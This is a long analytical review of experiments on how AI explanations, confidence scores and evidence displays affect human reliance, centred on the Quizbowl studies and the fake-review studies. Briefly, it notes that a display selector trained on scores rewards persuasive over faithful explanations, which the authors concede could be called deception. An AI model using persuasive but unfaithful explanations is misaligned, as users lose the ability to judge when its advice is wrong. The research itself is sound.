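Most people don't know how often the model errs on cases like the one in front of them. A calibrated confidence score provides this information, and it can help even a person who knows nothing about the task. Guo and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't know how inputs or predictions relate to the truth has no basis for judging an interpretation. An interpretation can help such a person only by stating something about the truth directly, such as the chance that the prediction is correct, so highlighted words wouldn't be enough.

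People also can't read every input feature. Each diabetic patient's record in Koh and Liang's data had 127 features, and a doctor in a hurry gets only a rough impression of it. Highlights can help if working out what they imply about the patient takes her less effort than reading everything. They do harm if the model missed an important symptom and she reads only the highlighted features.

Relevant examples help because people haven't seen the training cases. A doctor may learn a lot from four similar patients, although an ideal reasoner would gain nothing from them because she already knows how many such patients have the disease. But four patients are a small sample. If 60% of similar patients are ill, there is an 18% chance that at most one of four chosen at random is ill.

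Some people know the odds and still choose badly because they are tired or short of time. An interpretation could help them decide when to adopt the model's answer. Guo and colleagues suggest that they might check whether the highlighted features match their own reasons. This works only if the model is right more often when the highlighted features look sensible.

### Who was right before and after the advice

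Payoffs measure how good the decisions were, but not whether the advice changed them. In most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people decided first, then saw the advice and could revise their answer. This gives eight possible outcomes:

| Person at first | AI | Person at the end | Judged by AI and final answer | Judged by what changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted |
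| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |

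The last column follows *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), which leaves out cases where the person's first answer matched the AI's advice. In those cases, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment, and someone who would have made the same mistake alone wasn't misled by the advice. The paper calculates two rates from the remaining cases: how often people who were wrong at first switch to correct advice, and how often people who were right at first reject wrong advice.

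Of the 22 papers in Raees and Papangelis's review, ten used the older scheme and ten used this one. The other two used a scheme that calls a switch from a wrong answer to correct advice "beneficial over-reliance", so "over-reliance" can describe a success or a failure.

Keeping the two rates separate matters because an interpretation can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw examples switched to correct advice more often than people who saw only important features, but they kept their own correct answers less often than people who saw no explanation. Both estimates were imprecise, and the first difference could be anywhere between 0.3% and 32.9%.

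A score for appropriate reliance combines following right advice with overriding wrong advice. When advice is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise this score, even if they get no better at telling good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and there was no sign that they had become better at judging which advice was good.

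*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects to judging reliance by how each case turns out. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. Following the AI is clearly sensible, yet judging by outcome would label it overreliance whenever the AI was wrong. Fok and Weld would call reliance appropriate if the person follows whichever of the two is more likely to be right, given what she knows at the time.

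One proposal is to measure the accuracy of the person and the AI together. In an example, Avery classifies 80% of images correctly, Blake 50% and the AI only 10%. Both people can tell from the AI's explanations exactly when it is right, so they accept those answers and solve the rest themselves. Avery's accuracy rises to 82% and Blake's to 55%. Both achieve complementary performance even though the AI is nearly always wrong. They also rely on it equally well, although their final accuracy is very different.

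### Does the person need to verify the answer?

Avery and Blake benefit because they can check each answer. Fok and Weld argue that, in general, an interpretation leads to complementary performance only to the extent that it lets the person verify the model's answer. Its faithfulness to the model matters much less for a single decision.

Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that says whether there is a route through a maze. A person who sees only "yes" must trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the route, she can follow it and check that it never crosses a wall. They compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, where finding a solution can take an extremely long time but checking one is quick.

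A small change to the question can make the same drawing much less useful. If the AI has to say which of three exits is closest, a route to one exit doesn't verify the answer, though the shortest routes to all three would. Highlighting can also leave an answer unverified. If the source is reliable, a highlighted sentence saying that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm is enough to confirm his birthplace. But highlighted praise in a film review doesn't show that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. When the model is right but its reasons look wrong, a person may reject the correct answer, and even if she doesn't, she has to solve the problem herself.

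To support the claim, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the interpretation let people verify the model's prediction in five of them, including Feng and Boyd-Graber's quiz, and all five showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, people who saw only the model's predictions and confidence also achieved it. The pattern is strong, but Fok and Weld sorted the experiments after the results were known, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

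Guo and colleagues reply that verifiability matters only insofar as an interpretation reveals the truth directly, and that focusing on it ignores how interpretations, predictions and inputs vary together. Suppose a model reads lung scans and is right 80% of the time overall, but only 55% of the time when its highlight falls outside the lung. A doctor who is right 70% of the time, including on those scans, should use her own judgement for them. Her accuracy on them will be 15 percentage points higher than if she had followed the model, and she doesn't need to verify any individual answer.

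Fok and Weld also mention highlights outside the lung, as a warning that something is wrong with the model. They describe verification as a spectrum, so they could count this warning as a weak form of it. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "verification" means. Counting anything that changes the odds as partial verification makes the claim hard to dispute but uninformative. If the person must be able to settle the answer, the lung example shows that the claim is too strong. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of earlier experiments also found that highlights and examples helped people detect fake reviews, although neither lets people verify whether a review is fake. This doesn't show that people can usually use such weak clues well enough to outperform the model.

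Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared material that people could check with material that told them what to think. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, with help from an AI fact-checker. These are the results for the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower:

| Help | Participants' accuracy when the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
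|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |

Search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided participants when the AI was wrong. These results fit Fok and Weld's view, since people can check a quotation against the sentence. Web quotations can also contain facts that are in neither the sentence nor the prediction, so they could help even the ideal reasoner.

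The AI fact-checker and the participants were more accurate together than either was alone. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, and a majority vote of unaided people was right on 80.6%. Jain and colleagues then used the AI's ratings where its confidence was high and people's votes for the other 280 sentences, which raised accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% when those people also had search results and quotations. The confidence scores helped here by determining who judged each sentence, and people didn't have to interpret them. In a later round, when participants had more practice, quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and a display with the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence reduced it.

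### Do people look at interpretations?

People who don't read an interpretation can't use it to verify an answer. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had planned to compare explanation designs, but found that many participants barely looked at the explanations. Participants saw the records of 15 university students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. They then saw an AI's suggestion, which was right for 11 of the 15 students, and made a final choice. One group saw the suggestion without an explanation. The other groups also saw how much each feature had contributed, shown as highlights in the data table, a bar chart or text.

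In the chart and text groups, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of those who saw it did not follow it. The 283 people in the whole analysis spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. They took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI's answer matched theirs as when it didn't.

The hidden instruction makes the problem look worse than it is. It appeared with the easiest of the 15 students, for whom the AI's suggestion matched every participant's first choice. Spillner and colleagues also admit that they hid it too well. Participants who decided quickly were also no less accurate. People were right 65.5% of the time at first and 72.3% after seeing the AI's suggestion, but they would have been right 73% of the time if they had always copied it.

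When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. Texts and bar charts made people more likely to switch than no explanation did, but highlights containing the same information had no clear effect. Among people without experience of AI, those who saw texts switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, so the texts persuaded them but did little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

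People who do look at an explanation may look less at the case itself. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to study people working on hospital shift plans. When the AI's advice came with explanations, they gave a larger share of their attention to the advice and a smaller share to the plan. The paper suggests that they had less need to check the plan by eye. But if the advice is wrong, they would find the evidence in the plan. Similarly, the diagram of medical claims described earlier led people to check outside sources less.

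People can be much more diligent than Spillner and colleagues' participants. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, with two evidence documents available on the same screen as each verdict. Of these participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies, where the evidence was behind links to other websites, people clicked on only 10–28% of the links.

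Convenience probably explains some of the difference, but the task also encouraged checking, because participants had to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, and half the verdicts were wrong. Written explanations reduced checking. Among people who saw only the verdict and its certainty, 83% opened every document, compared with 55–57% of those who also had a written explanation. The explanations didn't change how often people accepted wrong verdicts, so opening fewer documents did no measurable harm.

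### The effort of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. Suppose an AI is wrong about one maze in five, solving a maze takes four minutes, and tracing the AI's route takes 20 seconds. If you trace every route and solve only the mazes where the route is wrong, you spend an average of 68 seconds per maze, or 5 minutes 40 seconds per error avoided. Without the route, you would have to solve every maze, which takes 20 minutes per error avoided. If solving a maze takes only 20 seconds, the route can't save you much time.

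The researchers tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested the correct one 80% of the time. Some people also saw its route as a highlighted line, which passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. On small and medium mazes, the line made no difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the line accepted wrong suggestions less often.

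Two of the other experiments varied how hard the route was to check. Some people got the route as a written list of turns, which they had to match to the maze. For others, everything after the illegal crossing was blue, so the error was easy to spot. The less effort checking took, the more the explanation reduced overreliance. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned more for correct answers. These results come from a task where anyone can recognise an error once they look for it, whereas in the biopsy case a doctor could easily examine every highlighted feature and still not know whether the patient was ill.

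Designers can also make people put in the effort, for example by having them wait before seeing the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct advice. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

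## The quiz experiments that compared all three forms

Feng and Boyd-Graber tested all three forms in the game Quizbowl. While a player checks the computer's answer, an opponent may answer first and take the question, whereas checking a maze route takes only a little time. In *Quizbowl*, Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues (2019) give an example question about an opera. The first clue is that the librettist played a character at the premiere who asks for a glass of wine as his dying wish. The last clue asks for a Mozart opera named after an enchanted woodwind instrument. Only someone who knows *The Magic Flute* well will recognise the first clue, but almost anyone can answer by the end.

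A player who buzzes has to answer. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 5, so a guess gains points on average if it has more than a one in three chance of being right. But the player could wait for another clue. Suppose she is 60% sure of an answer. Buzzing now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5, or 4 points on average. The next clue would make her 90% sure, and buzzing then would be worth 8.5 points if nobody else had answered. If there is a 60% chance that an opponent will answer first, waiting is worth only 3.4 points, so she should buzz now.

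With a computer teammate, she also has to judge its guesses. The computer may suggest the Congo when she has no idea which river the question describes, and she must decide whether that guess is good enough yet. New guesses appear every four words, so a 100-word question could require about 25 such decisions. Ignoring the computer puts her at a disadvantage because it has information that people don't. Feng and Boyd-Graber note that computers are good at identifying quotations and stock clues, and that people are better at wordplay and at chaining facts together, as in "predecessor of the Queen who pardoned Alan Turing".

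The format also lets experimenters measure how early people answer, as well as whether they are right. *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* (2019) argues that nearly every Quizbowl question separates strong players from weak ones, because the stronger player can answer earlier. A display might therefore help someone answer sooner, even on a question they would have got right without it.

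### The 2019 experiment

Feng and Boyd-Graber collected 160 questions that the Quizbowl community had not seen. They recruited 40 experts from an online Quizbowl forum and 40 novices from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. The experts played live against one another, with prizes for finishing all the questions. The novices played without opponents and had to answer at least 20 questions and end with a positive score. After removing people who had answered very few questions, they had 1,983 answers from 30 experts and 600 from 30 novices. Seven experts answered all 160 questions, while novices usually stopped at 20.

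The teammate was the search-based guesser described at the start, and the program could switch its guess list, highlights and evidence snippets on or off separately, making eight combinations, including no help at all. The program chose a new combination at random for each player on each question, so two experts in the same game could see different screens. It favoured combinations the player had seen less often, weighting each by 20 minus the number of times it had already appeared. If a player had seen highlights alone 5 times and evidence alone 10 times, highlights alone were one and a half times as likely to come next (15 to 10).

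This design compares each player with themselves, which matters because Quizbowl players differ greatly in skill. It works better for the experts, since a novice who answered 20 questions saw each combination only two or three times.

### What the regression measures

A player may get a question right because she is good, because the question is easy or because the display helped. To separate these causes, Feng and Boyd-Graber fitted a logistic regression, which adds up a coefficient for each factor and converts the sum into a probability with the sigmoid function:

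P(correct) = sigmoid(baseline + display combination + player + question + *w* × buzzing position)

| Factor | Coefficients for novices | Coefficients for experts |
|---|---|---|
| Combination of displays | 8 | 8 |
| Player | 30 | 30 |
| Question | 160 | 160 |
| How much of the question had appeared at the buzz | 1 | 1 |
| Number of active players, and accuracy of the best one | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 199 | 201 |
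| Answers available | 600 | 1,983 |

A positive coefficient means that a display was associated with more correct answers. How much a coefficient changes the chance of a correct answer depends on the starting chance. A coefficient of 0.4 would raise a 50% chance to 60%, but a 90% chance only to 93%. Each combination of displays has its own coefficient, so the regression can also measure whether two displays work better together. If highlights alone had a coefficient of 0.3, evidence alone 0.2 and the two together 0.6, the pair's coefficient would be 0.1 more than the sum of their separate coefficients.

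The novices gave 600 answers, fewer than four per question on average, so the regression could estimate each question's difficulty only roughly. Each combination of displays had about 75 novice answers. By a rough calculation, if half the answers were right, chance alone could make two combinations differ by 16 percentage points (at the 95% level). For the experts, with about 248 answers per combination, the figure is about 9 points. The text of the 2019 paper gives no standard errors, confidence intervals or p-values for the coefficients, so readers can't tell which differences are larger than chance would produce.

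Including the buzzing position also complicates the results, because displays affect when people buzz. The coefficients describe accuracy among buzzes at the same point in a question and leave out any benefit or harm from buzzing earlier. It's hard to say whether this raises or lowers them, because an early buzz may come from a player who has seen too few clues or from one who recognised the answer at once. Feng and Boyd-Graber analysed buzzing positions separately.

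### What helped experts and novices

Highlights were the most helpful single display for experts, and evidence was the most helpful for novices. Experts gained something extra from having both, perhaps because the program then highlighted the matching words in the snippets as well as in the question. Novices gained nothing extra from that pair. For them, the coefficient for the guess list and evidence together was lower than the sum of the two separate coefficients. Feng and Boyd-Graber call this a negative effect, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the pair was worse than no help.

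Feng and Boyd-Graber suggest that experts use evidence more effectively because they know when they can look away from the question and can judge whether a snippet is relevant. Novices may have had too much to read. This could explain why only experts gained from combining highlights with evidence, but not why evidence was the best single display for novices. A highlight on "Lualaba" may have been little help to a novice who didn't know the name, whereas a snippet gave her a sentence to compare with the question.

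The displays also affected how early people buzzed. Novices buzzed much later than experts without help, but at about the same point with it, though they were less accurate. They gave more correct answers early in the question, and more wrong ones. Experts gave more correct answers early without becoming noticeably more aggressive. Highlights sped up answers the most for both groups.

Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the computer too much and could not tell its good suggestions from its bad ones. The random assignment of displays supports part of this conclusion, because the same novices buzzed earlier when they had help. The comparison with experts is weaker, since the groups also differed in pay and competition. Novices had no opponents, so they could wait for more clues without risk of losing the question. Buzzing early was a poor way to score points, but it let them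 finish a paid task sooner. We can't tell how much of the difference between the groups came from misplaced trust and how much from wanting to finish.

One question shows how evidence could help. It asked for an essay that inspired Martin Luther King and Gandhi, written after its author refused to pay a poll tax that supported the Mexican-American War. Players with the evidence saw a snippet about Thoreau refusing to pay his poll tax because he opposed the war and slavery, and spending a night in jail. Eight of the twelve experts who answered were right. The three of them who had the evidence all answered before the halfway point, while nobody without it answered correctly until 72% of the question had appeared. The snippet gave the author's name, which the clues shown so far did not, and a player who knew Thoreau's work could then identify the essay as *Civil Disobedience*.

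On another question, the evidence failed to convince people of a correct guess. The clue described a man whose book first appeared with a preface by Andreas Osiander, titled *Ad Lectorem*. The computer guessed Copernicus and showed a snippet describing the *Ad Lectorem* preface to his book as "not actually by him". This supports the guess, since the clue also attributes the preface to someone else. But three experts rejected the guess and gave other answers before the halfway point. Feng and Boyd-Graber blame the confusing "not". The highlights correctly marked "book", "preface" and "Ad Lectorem" as matching words, but couldn't show what the sentence said about them. A reader with more time would probably have worked it out.

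### Other explanations for the ranking

The program took the highlighted words from the retrieved documents, so players who saw only the highlights still saw part of the evidence, without the text around it. The experiment therefore compared two ways of showing the same match.

Each display also had a fixed place, and only the highlights were in the question, where players were already looking. Feng and Boyd-Graber acknowledge that this may have led players to pay less attention to some displays. They considered putting every display in the same place, but highlights belong in the question, and evidence is easiest to compare with the question when the two are side by side. They also worried that changing the layout on every question might confuse players, and suggested adding warm-up questions or keeping one layout for several questions in a row.

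Because nobody measured where the players looked, Feng and Boyd-Graber write that they can't tell how much of an improvement came from players using a display, and that correlation does not establish causation. This is slightly too modest, because the program assigned the displays at random, so the experiment can show that displaying evidence caused an improvement. It can't show how the displays helped, which eye tracking would have made clearer.

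Turning off the guess list also hid the computer's answer, so a player with only highlights had to think of the answer herself. Evidence may have given away more, since the published picture of the evidence panel has "for Congo River" above the snippets. If that heading stayed when the guess list was off, novices with only evidence could still see the answer, which might be why evidence helped them most. It would also explain why the guess list and evidence together helped less than the sum of their separate effects, since seeing the answer a second time adds little. The paper doesn't test this explanation against information overload.

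The experiment also can't show complementary performance. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that Feng and Boyd-Graber's 2019 paper doesn't give the computer's own accuracy on the questions, only that such systems had beaten top trivia players. It lists the quiz among studies in which the AI would have done better alone, but Fok and Weld counted the same quiz as a success for complementary performance. Without the computer's score on these 160 questions, the 2019 results support neither classification. The computer also had no rule for when to buzz, which it would have needed to play alone.

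### Letting a program choose the displays

If experts and novices need different displays, a program could learn what helps each person. In their 2022 follow-up, Feng and Boyd-Graber built a selector that chose which displays to switch on for each question. The top guess was always visible. The selector could add the list of alternatives, Autopilot's advice, evidence and highlights, and it could now switch highlights on separately for the question and the evidence. It could use five combinations of evidence and highlights. With each one, it could turn alternatives and Autopilot on or off independently, which made 20 configurations.

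The selector had to balance using a configuration that had worked against trying others that might be better. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after slot machines with unknown payouts. The selector used an algorithm called LinUCB and worked like this:

1. Describe the situation in numbers. These include the guesser's confidence and how it has changed, the player's accuracy and usual buzzing position, how much text the highlights cover, and BERT's representation of the question.
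2. Predict the player's score on the question under each configuration.
3. Add a bonus to configurations whose effects are still uncertain, and choose the one with the highest total.
4. Keep that configuration for the whole question, while updating the guesses, snippets and highlighted words as more clues appear.
5. Use the player's result to improve the next choice.

Suppose the selector predicts a score of 0.20 for highlights, which it has tried often, and 0.18 for evidence, which it has hardly tried. If it adds a bonus of 0.01 to highlights and 0.05 to evidence, the totals are 0.21 and 0.23, so it shows evidence. As it collects more results, the bonuses shrink and the predictions matter more.

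The score was expected wins, which estimates the chance that an answer would have beaten an opponent. Rodriguez and colleagues had derived its weights from earlier games. A correct answer counts as 0.3 halfway through a question and 0.05 at the end. This rewards speed much more than the game's points do. A halfway guess with a 30% chance of being right is worth 0.09 expected wins, more than a sure correct answer at the end. In game points, the same guess loses half a point on average.

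Twenty crowdworkers played 60 questions each without opponents. Twenty experts played a live tournament of 144 new questions in three rooms, and after each of the six rounds the best fifth of each room moved up and the worst fifth moved down. The conditions were:

| Condition | What the player saw besides the top guess |
|---|---|
| None (crowdworkers only) | Nothing |
| Everything | All displays |
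| Autopilot | Advice to buzz or wait |
| Random | A random configuration for each question |
| Selective | The selector's choice for each question |
| AI-only | No player: the computer followed Autopilot |

Players with the selector had the highest average score of any group with a human player. Experts with the selector beat both the experts who saw everything and the AI alone. Feng and Boyd-Graber describe showing everything as the most effective option in 2019, so it was a strong baseline. Among crowdworkers, the selector was only slightly better than showing everything, and about as good as the AI alone. Crowdworkers who saw just the top guess did much worse than the AI alone.

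These averages come from very small groups. The 2022 paper doesn't give the group sizes, but an even split would put five experts or four crowdworkers in each. With five people per group, two averages must differ by about one and a half times the standard deviation between players to pass a standard significance test. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, conformal sets improved accuracy by less than half that much, and measuring the improvement took 450 participants. The 2022 paper reports no significance tests or confidence intervals, so one or two unusually strong players in the selector group could account for its lead. The experts' scores also depended on one another, because a fast opponent leaves fewer chances to answer.

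Feng and Boyd-Graber note that the experts' lead over the players who saw everything grew during the game, and suggest that the selector was learning about the experts and they were getting used to it. But the scores are running totals, so the lead would also grow if the experts' advantage per question stayed constant. A constant advantage of 0.05 per question, for example, would give a lead of 3 after 60 questions and 7.2 after 144. A lead that grew faster later in the game would be evidence of learning.

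Players who saw only Autopilot scored below the AI alone, though they could have matched it by copying. This mainly shows that they didn't follow the advice exactly, although Feng and Boyd-Graber take it as a sign that the other groups were combining their own knowledge with the AI's. The crowdworkers with the selector only equalled the AI, so they gave no sign of complementary performance. The experts with the selector beat the AI, but they may have been better than it already. We don't know how they would have scored alone, because every human player in the study could see the AI's top guess.

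### What the selector learned to show

By the end of the expert tournament, the selector chose question highlights most often, then evidence, then alternatives. This matches the experts' ranking from 2019, which is informative because the guesser, its way of finding highlights and examples, and the position of the evidence had all changed. The program also now chose the question highlights first and then copied them to the evidence, the reverse of the 2019 procedure. But the highlights were still in the question itself, so their success could be partly due to position.

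The ranking emerged only after about 60 questions. Until then, the selector favored the list of alternatives, possibly because players found it easier to understand. The crowdworkers' whole game lasted 60 questions, and the paper gives a learned ranking only for experts, so it doesn't show whether evidence is still the best single display for novices. Feng and Boyd-Graber wanted to train one selector for both groups, but the competitive game was too hard for crowdworkers.

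Training a selector on scores also does not favor faithful displays. If the guesser is usually right, displays that persuade people to agree with it can raise the score, whether or not they are faithful. In a preprint of the paper, Feng and Boyd-Graber accept that their explanations could equally be called persuasion or even deception, and claim only that they can be useful.

A later study, *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023), suggests that this kind of selection can be worthwhile when the best kind of help varies from case to case. It tested a similar tool, Modiste, on 80 people. Modiste chose between kinds of help, such as a model's prediction or the consensus of human experts, rather than between forms of interpretation. In one task, the researchers blurred or corrupted pictures so that the best kind of help depended on the animal shown.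 People using one version of Modiste made significantly fewer errors than those given help by any fixed rule, though each condition had only five people.

In the other task, ten people per condition answered exam questions on four subjects, and the choice was whether to show them a language model's answer. Modiste was significantly better than giving no help, but no better than always showing the answer. Most participants did better when they saw the model's answer, so there was little to gain from hiding it. Bhatt and colleagues also ran simulations in which LinUCB, the algorithm from the quiz, usually did worse than a simpler method that looks up similar past cases. LinUCB assumes that the effect of each kind of help changes in a straight line with the numbers describing a case, which may be too simple for a quiz as well.

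### Quizbowl with language models

Boyd-Graber and others have since used the game to study teams with stronger AI partners. For *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues ran 24 matches with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On bonus questions, which a team discusses, the players first agreed on their own answer. They then saw two agents' answers, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, and gave a final answer.

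The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. An agent picked at random was right 59.4% of the time, and someone who always knew which of the two agents to believe would have been right 77.6% of the time. Because the final answers beat even that second figure, they are much clearer evidence of complementary performance than either earlier quiz provides, although the question writers looked for clues that people and computers find hard in different ways.

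Confidence scores did little to help teams choose between agents. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. An agent with 93% confidence said carbon, and one with 87% confidence gave the right answer, nitrogen. Different people had built the agents, so their confidence scores were not comparable. Teams rarely relied on confidence to revise an answer, and when they did, they were right only 52.3% of the time. Agreement between agents influenced them far more, but it could mislead them. When one agent repeated a team's own wrong answer, the team failed to adopt a correct alternative 64.5% of the time.

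Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues in the question. In one case, an agent with 95% confidence agreed with the players and another with 80% confidence disagreed. The players switched to the second agent's answer, which was correct, because that agent cited the wording of the question. This result fits the earlier quizzes, where the guess list ranked low and the highlights and evidence let players compare an answer with the clues. But Gor and colleagues did not assign the explanations at random, and they note that an agent that explains itself well may also be more accurate or have easier questions.

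## Other experiments comparing the forms

In their 2019 paper *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan compared highlights with similar examples. They tested each display with and without the model's answer.

### Detecting fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan asked participants to decide which hotel reviews were fake. The 1,600 reviews covered 20 hotels in Chicago. Half came from the travel site TripAdvisor, and paid crowdworkers had made up the rest. Lai and Tan trained a linear classifier on 80% of the reviews, and it classified 87% of the remaining 320 correctly. Each participant judged 20 of those 320 reviews, and each condition had 80 participants.

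One display, a heatmap, used blue to shade the ten words with the largest weights, with darker shades for larger weights. It did not show whether a word pointed to "fake" or "genuine". Another display added the most similar fake review and the most similar genuine review from the training data.

| What people saw besides the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's answer | 61.9% |
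| The answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The answer and a heatmap | 72.5% |
| The answer and a statement that the model was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Unaided people did no better than chance. Everything the experimenters added to the model's answer raised accuracy further, but even the best group scored more than 12 points lower than it would have if its members had always copied the model.

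Without the model's answer, highlights improved accuracy slightly and similar reviews had no significant effect. The gain from highlights may have come from the three practice reviews that everyone saw first. One of the practice fakes had the word "my" highlighted many times, and a participant reported looking for the same pattern afterwards. People who saw similar reviews without the answer spent an average of 14.4 minutes on the task, compared with 8.3 minutes for those who saw the answer and the model's accuracy.

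### Why random highlights helped

Lai and Tan also tested a heatmap that shaded the same number of words at random. They measured trust as the share of reviews on which people gave the same answer as the model. Trust was 78.7% with the real heatmap and 73.4% with the random one. People who saw the random heatmap agreed with the model significantly more often than people who saw only its answer, even though the random shading contained no information about the model's reasons.

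More agreement means higher accuracy if the model is much better than the person. Suppose a participant agrees with the model on a fraction *t* of the reviews, regardless of whether it is right. There are only two possible answers, so she is correct if she agrees with a right prediction or disagrees with a wrong one:

accuracy = 0.87*t* + 0.13(1 − *t*) = 0.13 + 0.74*t*

A person who agrees indiscriminately with the model half the time will be right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Each extra percentage point of agreement adds 0.74 points of accuracy, whatever her reason for agreeing. Her accuracy would therefore be 67.3% at 73.4% agreement and 71.2% at 78.7% agreement. People with the real heatmap got 72.5%, so indiscriminate agreement could account for nearly all of their success.

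The same two averages imply that people with the real heatmap accepted about 79% of the model's correct answers and about 74% of its wrong ones. Lai and Tan found no significant difference between those two rates, but they did find one for people with the random heatmap. We would expect the opposite if real highlights helped people catch the model's mistakes.

Lai and Tan argue that people must have got something useful from the real highlights, since these raised agreement more than random ones did. But the real highlights may have been more persuasive only because they looked more sensible, like the coloured content words in Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical heat map. This experiment can't easily separate the two explanations, because the model was so accurate that more agreement would improve results under either one. If the model had been right only 55% of the time, ten extra percentage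 points of indiscriminate agreement would have raised accuracy by one point.

### Claiming that the model is only 50% accurate

In another part of the study, Lai and Tan kept the model's predictions the same but told some participants that it was about 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. There were only two possible answers, so a model that was right 50% of the time would be no better than guessing, and anyone who believed that figure should have ignored the predictions. Yet participants shown that figure agreed with the model more than those shown no accuracy figure. This made them significantly more accurate, but only because the model was actually right 87% of the time.

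The effect largely disappeared when the experimenters explained that 50% meant the model was "correct 5 out of 10 times". Trust was about 10% lower than with the percentage alone, and accuracy was about 7% lower. Neither differed significantly from its level when participants saw no accuracy figure. Earlier psychological research had found that people understand frequencies better than probabilities, and Lai and Tan suggest the frequency helped their participants make sense of the number.

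This matters for uncertainty displays because a percentage may make a system look more trustworthy even if nobody interprets it. However, the number in this experiment described the model as a whole, so even people who understood it couldn't have used it to decide which individual predictions to doubt, as they could with a calibrated confidence score.

### The same analysis for two tasks

Guo and colleagues reanalysed this experiment and the main experiment in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* using their measure of behavioural value, the change in people's results when they see an interpretation. In the second experiment, Bansal and colleagues asked people whether reviews of books and beer were positive or negative, and tested four kinds of highlighting: words supporting the model's preferred answer, words supporting each of the two answers, a display that switched between those two, and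 highlights produced by an expert.

| Task | Display | Change in accuracy, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Heatmap | +10 (7 to 13) |
| | Two similar reviews | +8 (4 to 11) |
| | Random heatmap | +7 (3 to 10) |
| Sentiment of book reviews | Highlights for preferred answer | +1 (0 to 2) |
| | Highlights for both answers | 0 (−1 to 1) |
| | Switching between the two | +1 (0 to 2) |
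| | Expert highlights | 0 (−1 to 1) |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | Highlights for preferred answer | −1 (−2 to 0) |
| | Highlights for both answers | −2 (−3 to −1) |
| | Switching between the two | −1 (−2 to 0) |
| | Expert highlights | 0 (−1 to 1) |

In the fake-review task, showing similar reviews helped only one point more than random shading, well within the margin of error, so the experiment gives little reason to think that the content of the examples mattered. The real heatmap did three points better than the random one, close to the 3.9 points that the formula above predicts from the 5.3-point difference in agreement (5.3 × 0.74).

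Guo and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to how much people could still gain. In the hotel task, people's own decisions captured only about a fifth of the improvement that the reviews made possible. An ideal reasoner could have achieved roughly 40–50% of that possible improvement from the heatmap or the similar reviews alone. In the sentiment task, an ideal reasoner could have learned almost nothing from the highlights beyond what people's own decisions already revealed. Guo and colleagues say their calculation would have predicted the disappointing results before anyone ran the study. But they already knew those results when they did the calculation, so new experiments would be a better test.

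Their explanation also can't fully account for the hotel results. It makes sense that people who are bad at a task have more to gain, but a random heatmap gives them hardly anything to learn from, and their accuracy still rose seven points. They had room to improve that much, but the extra agreement seems to have caused the gain.

The two experiments also had different baselines. The comparison group in the hotel study saw only the model's answer, while the one in the sentiment study also saw the model's confidence. If the confidence score had already helped people decide when to follow the model, highlights would have had less room to help.

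### Examples that reveal the model's mistakes

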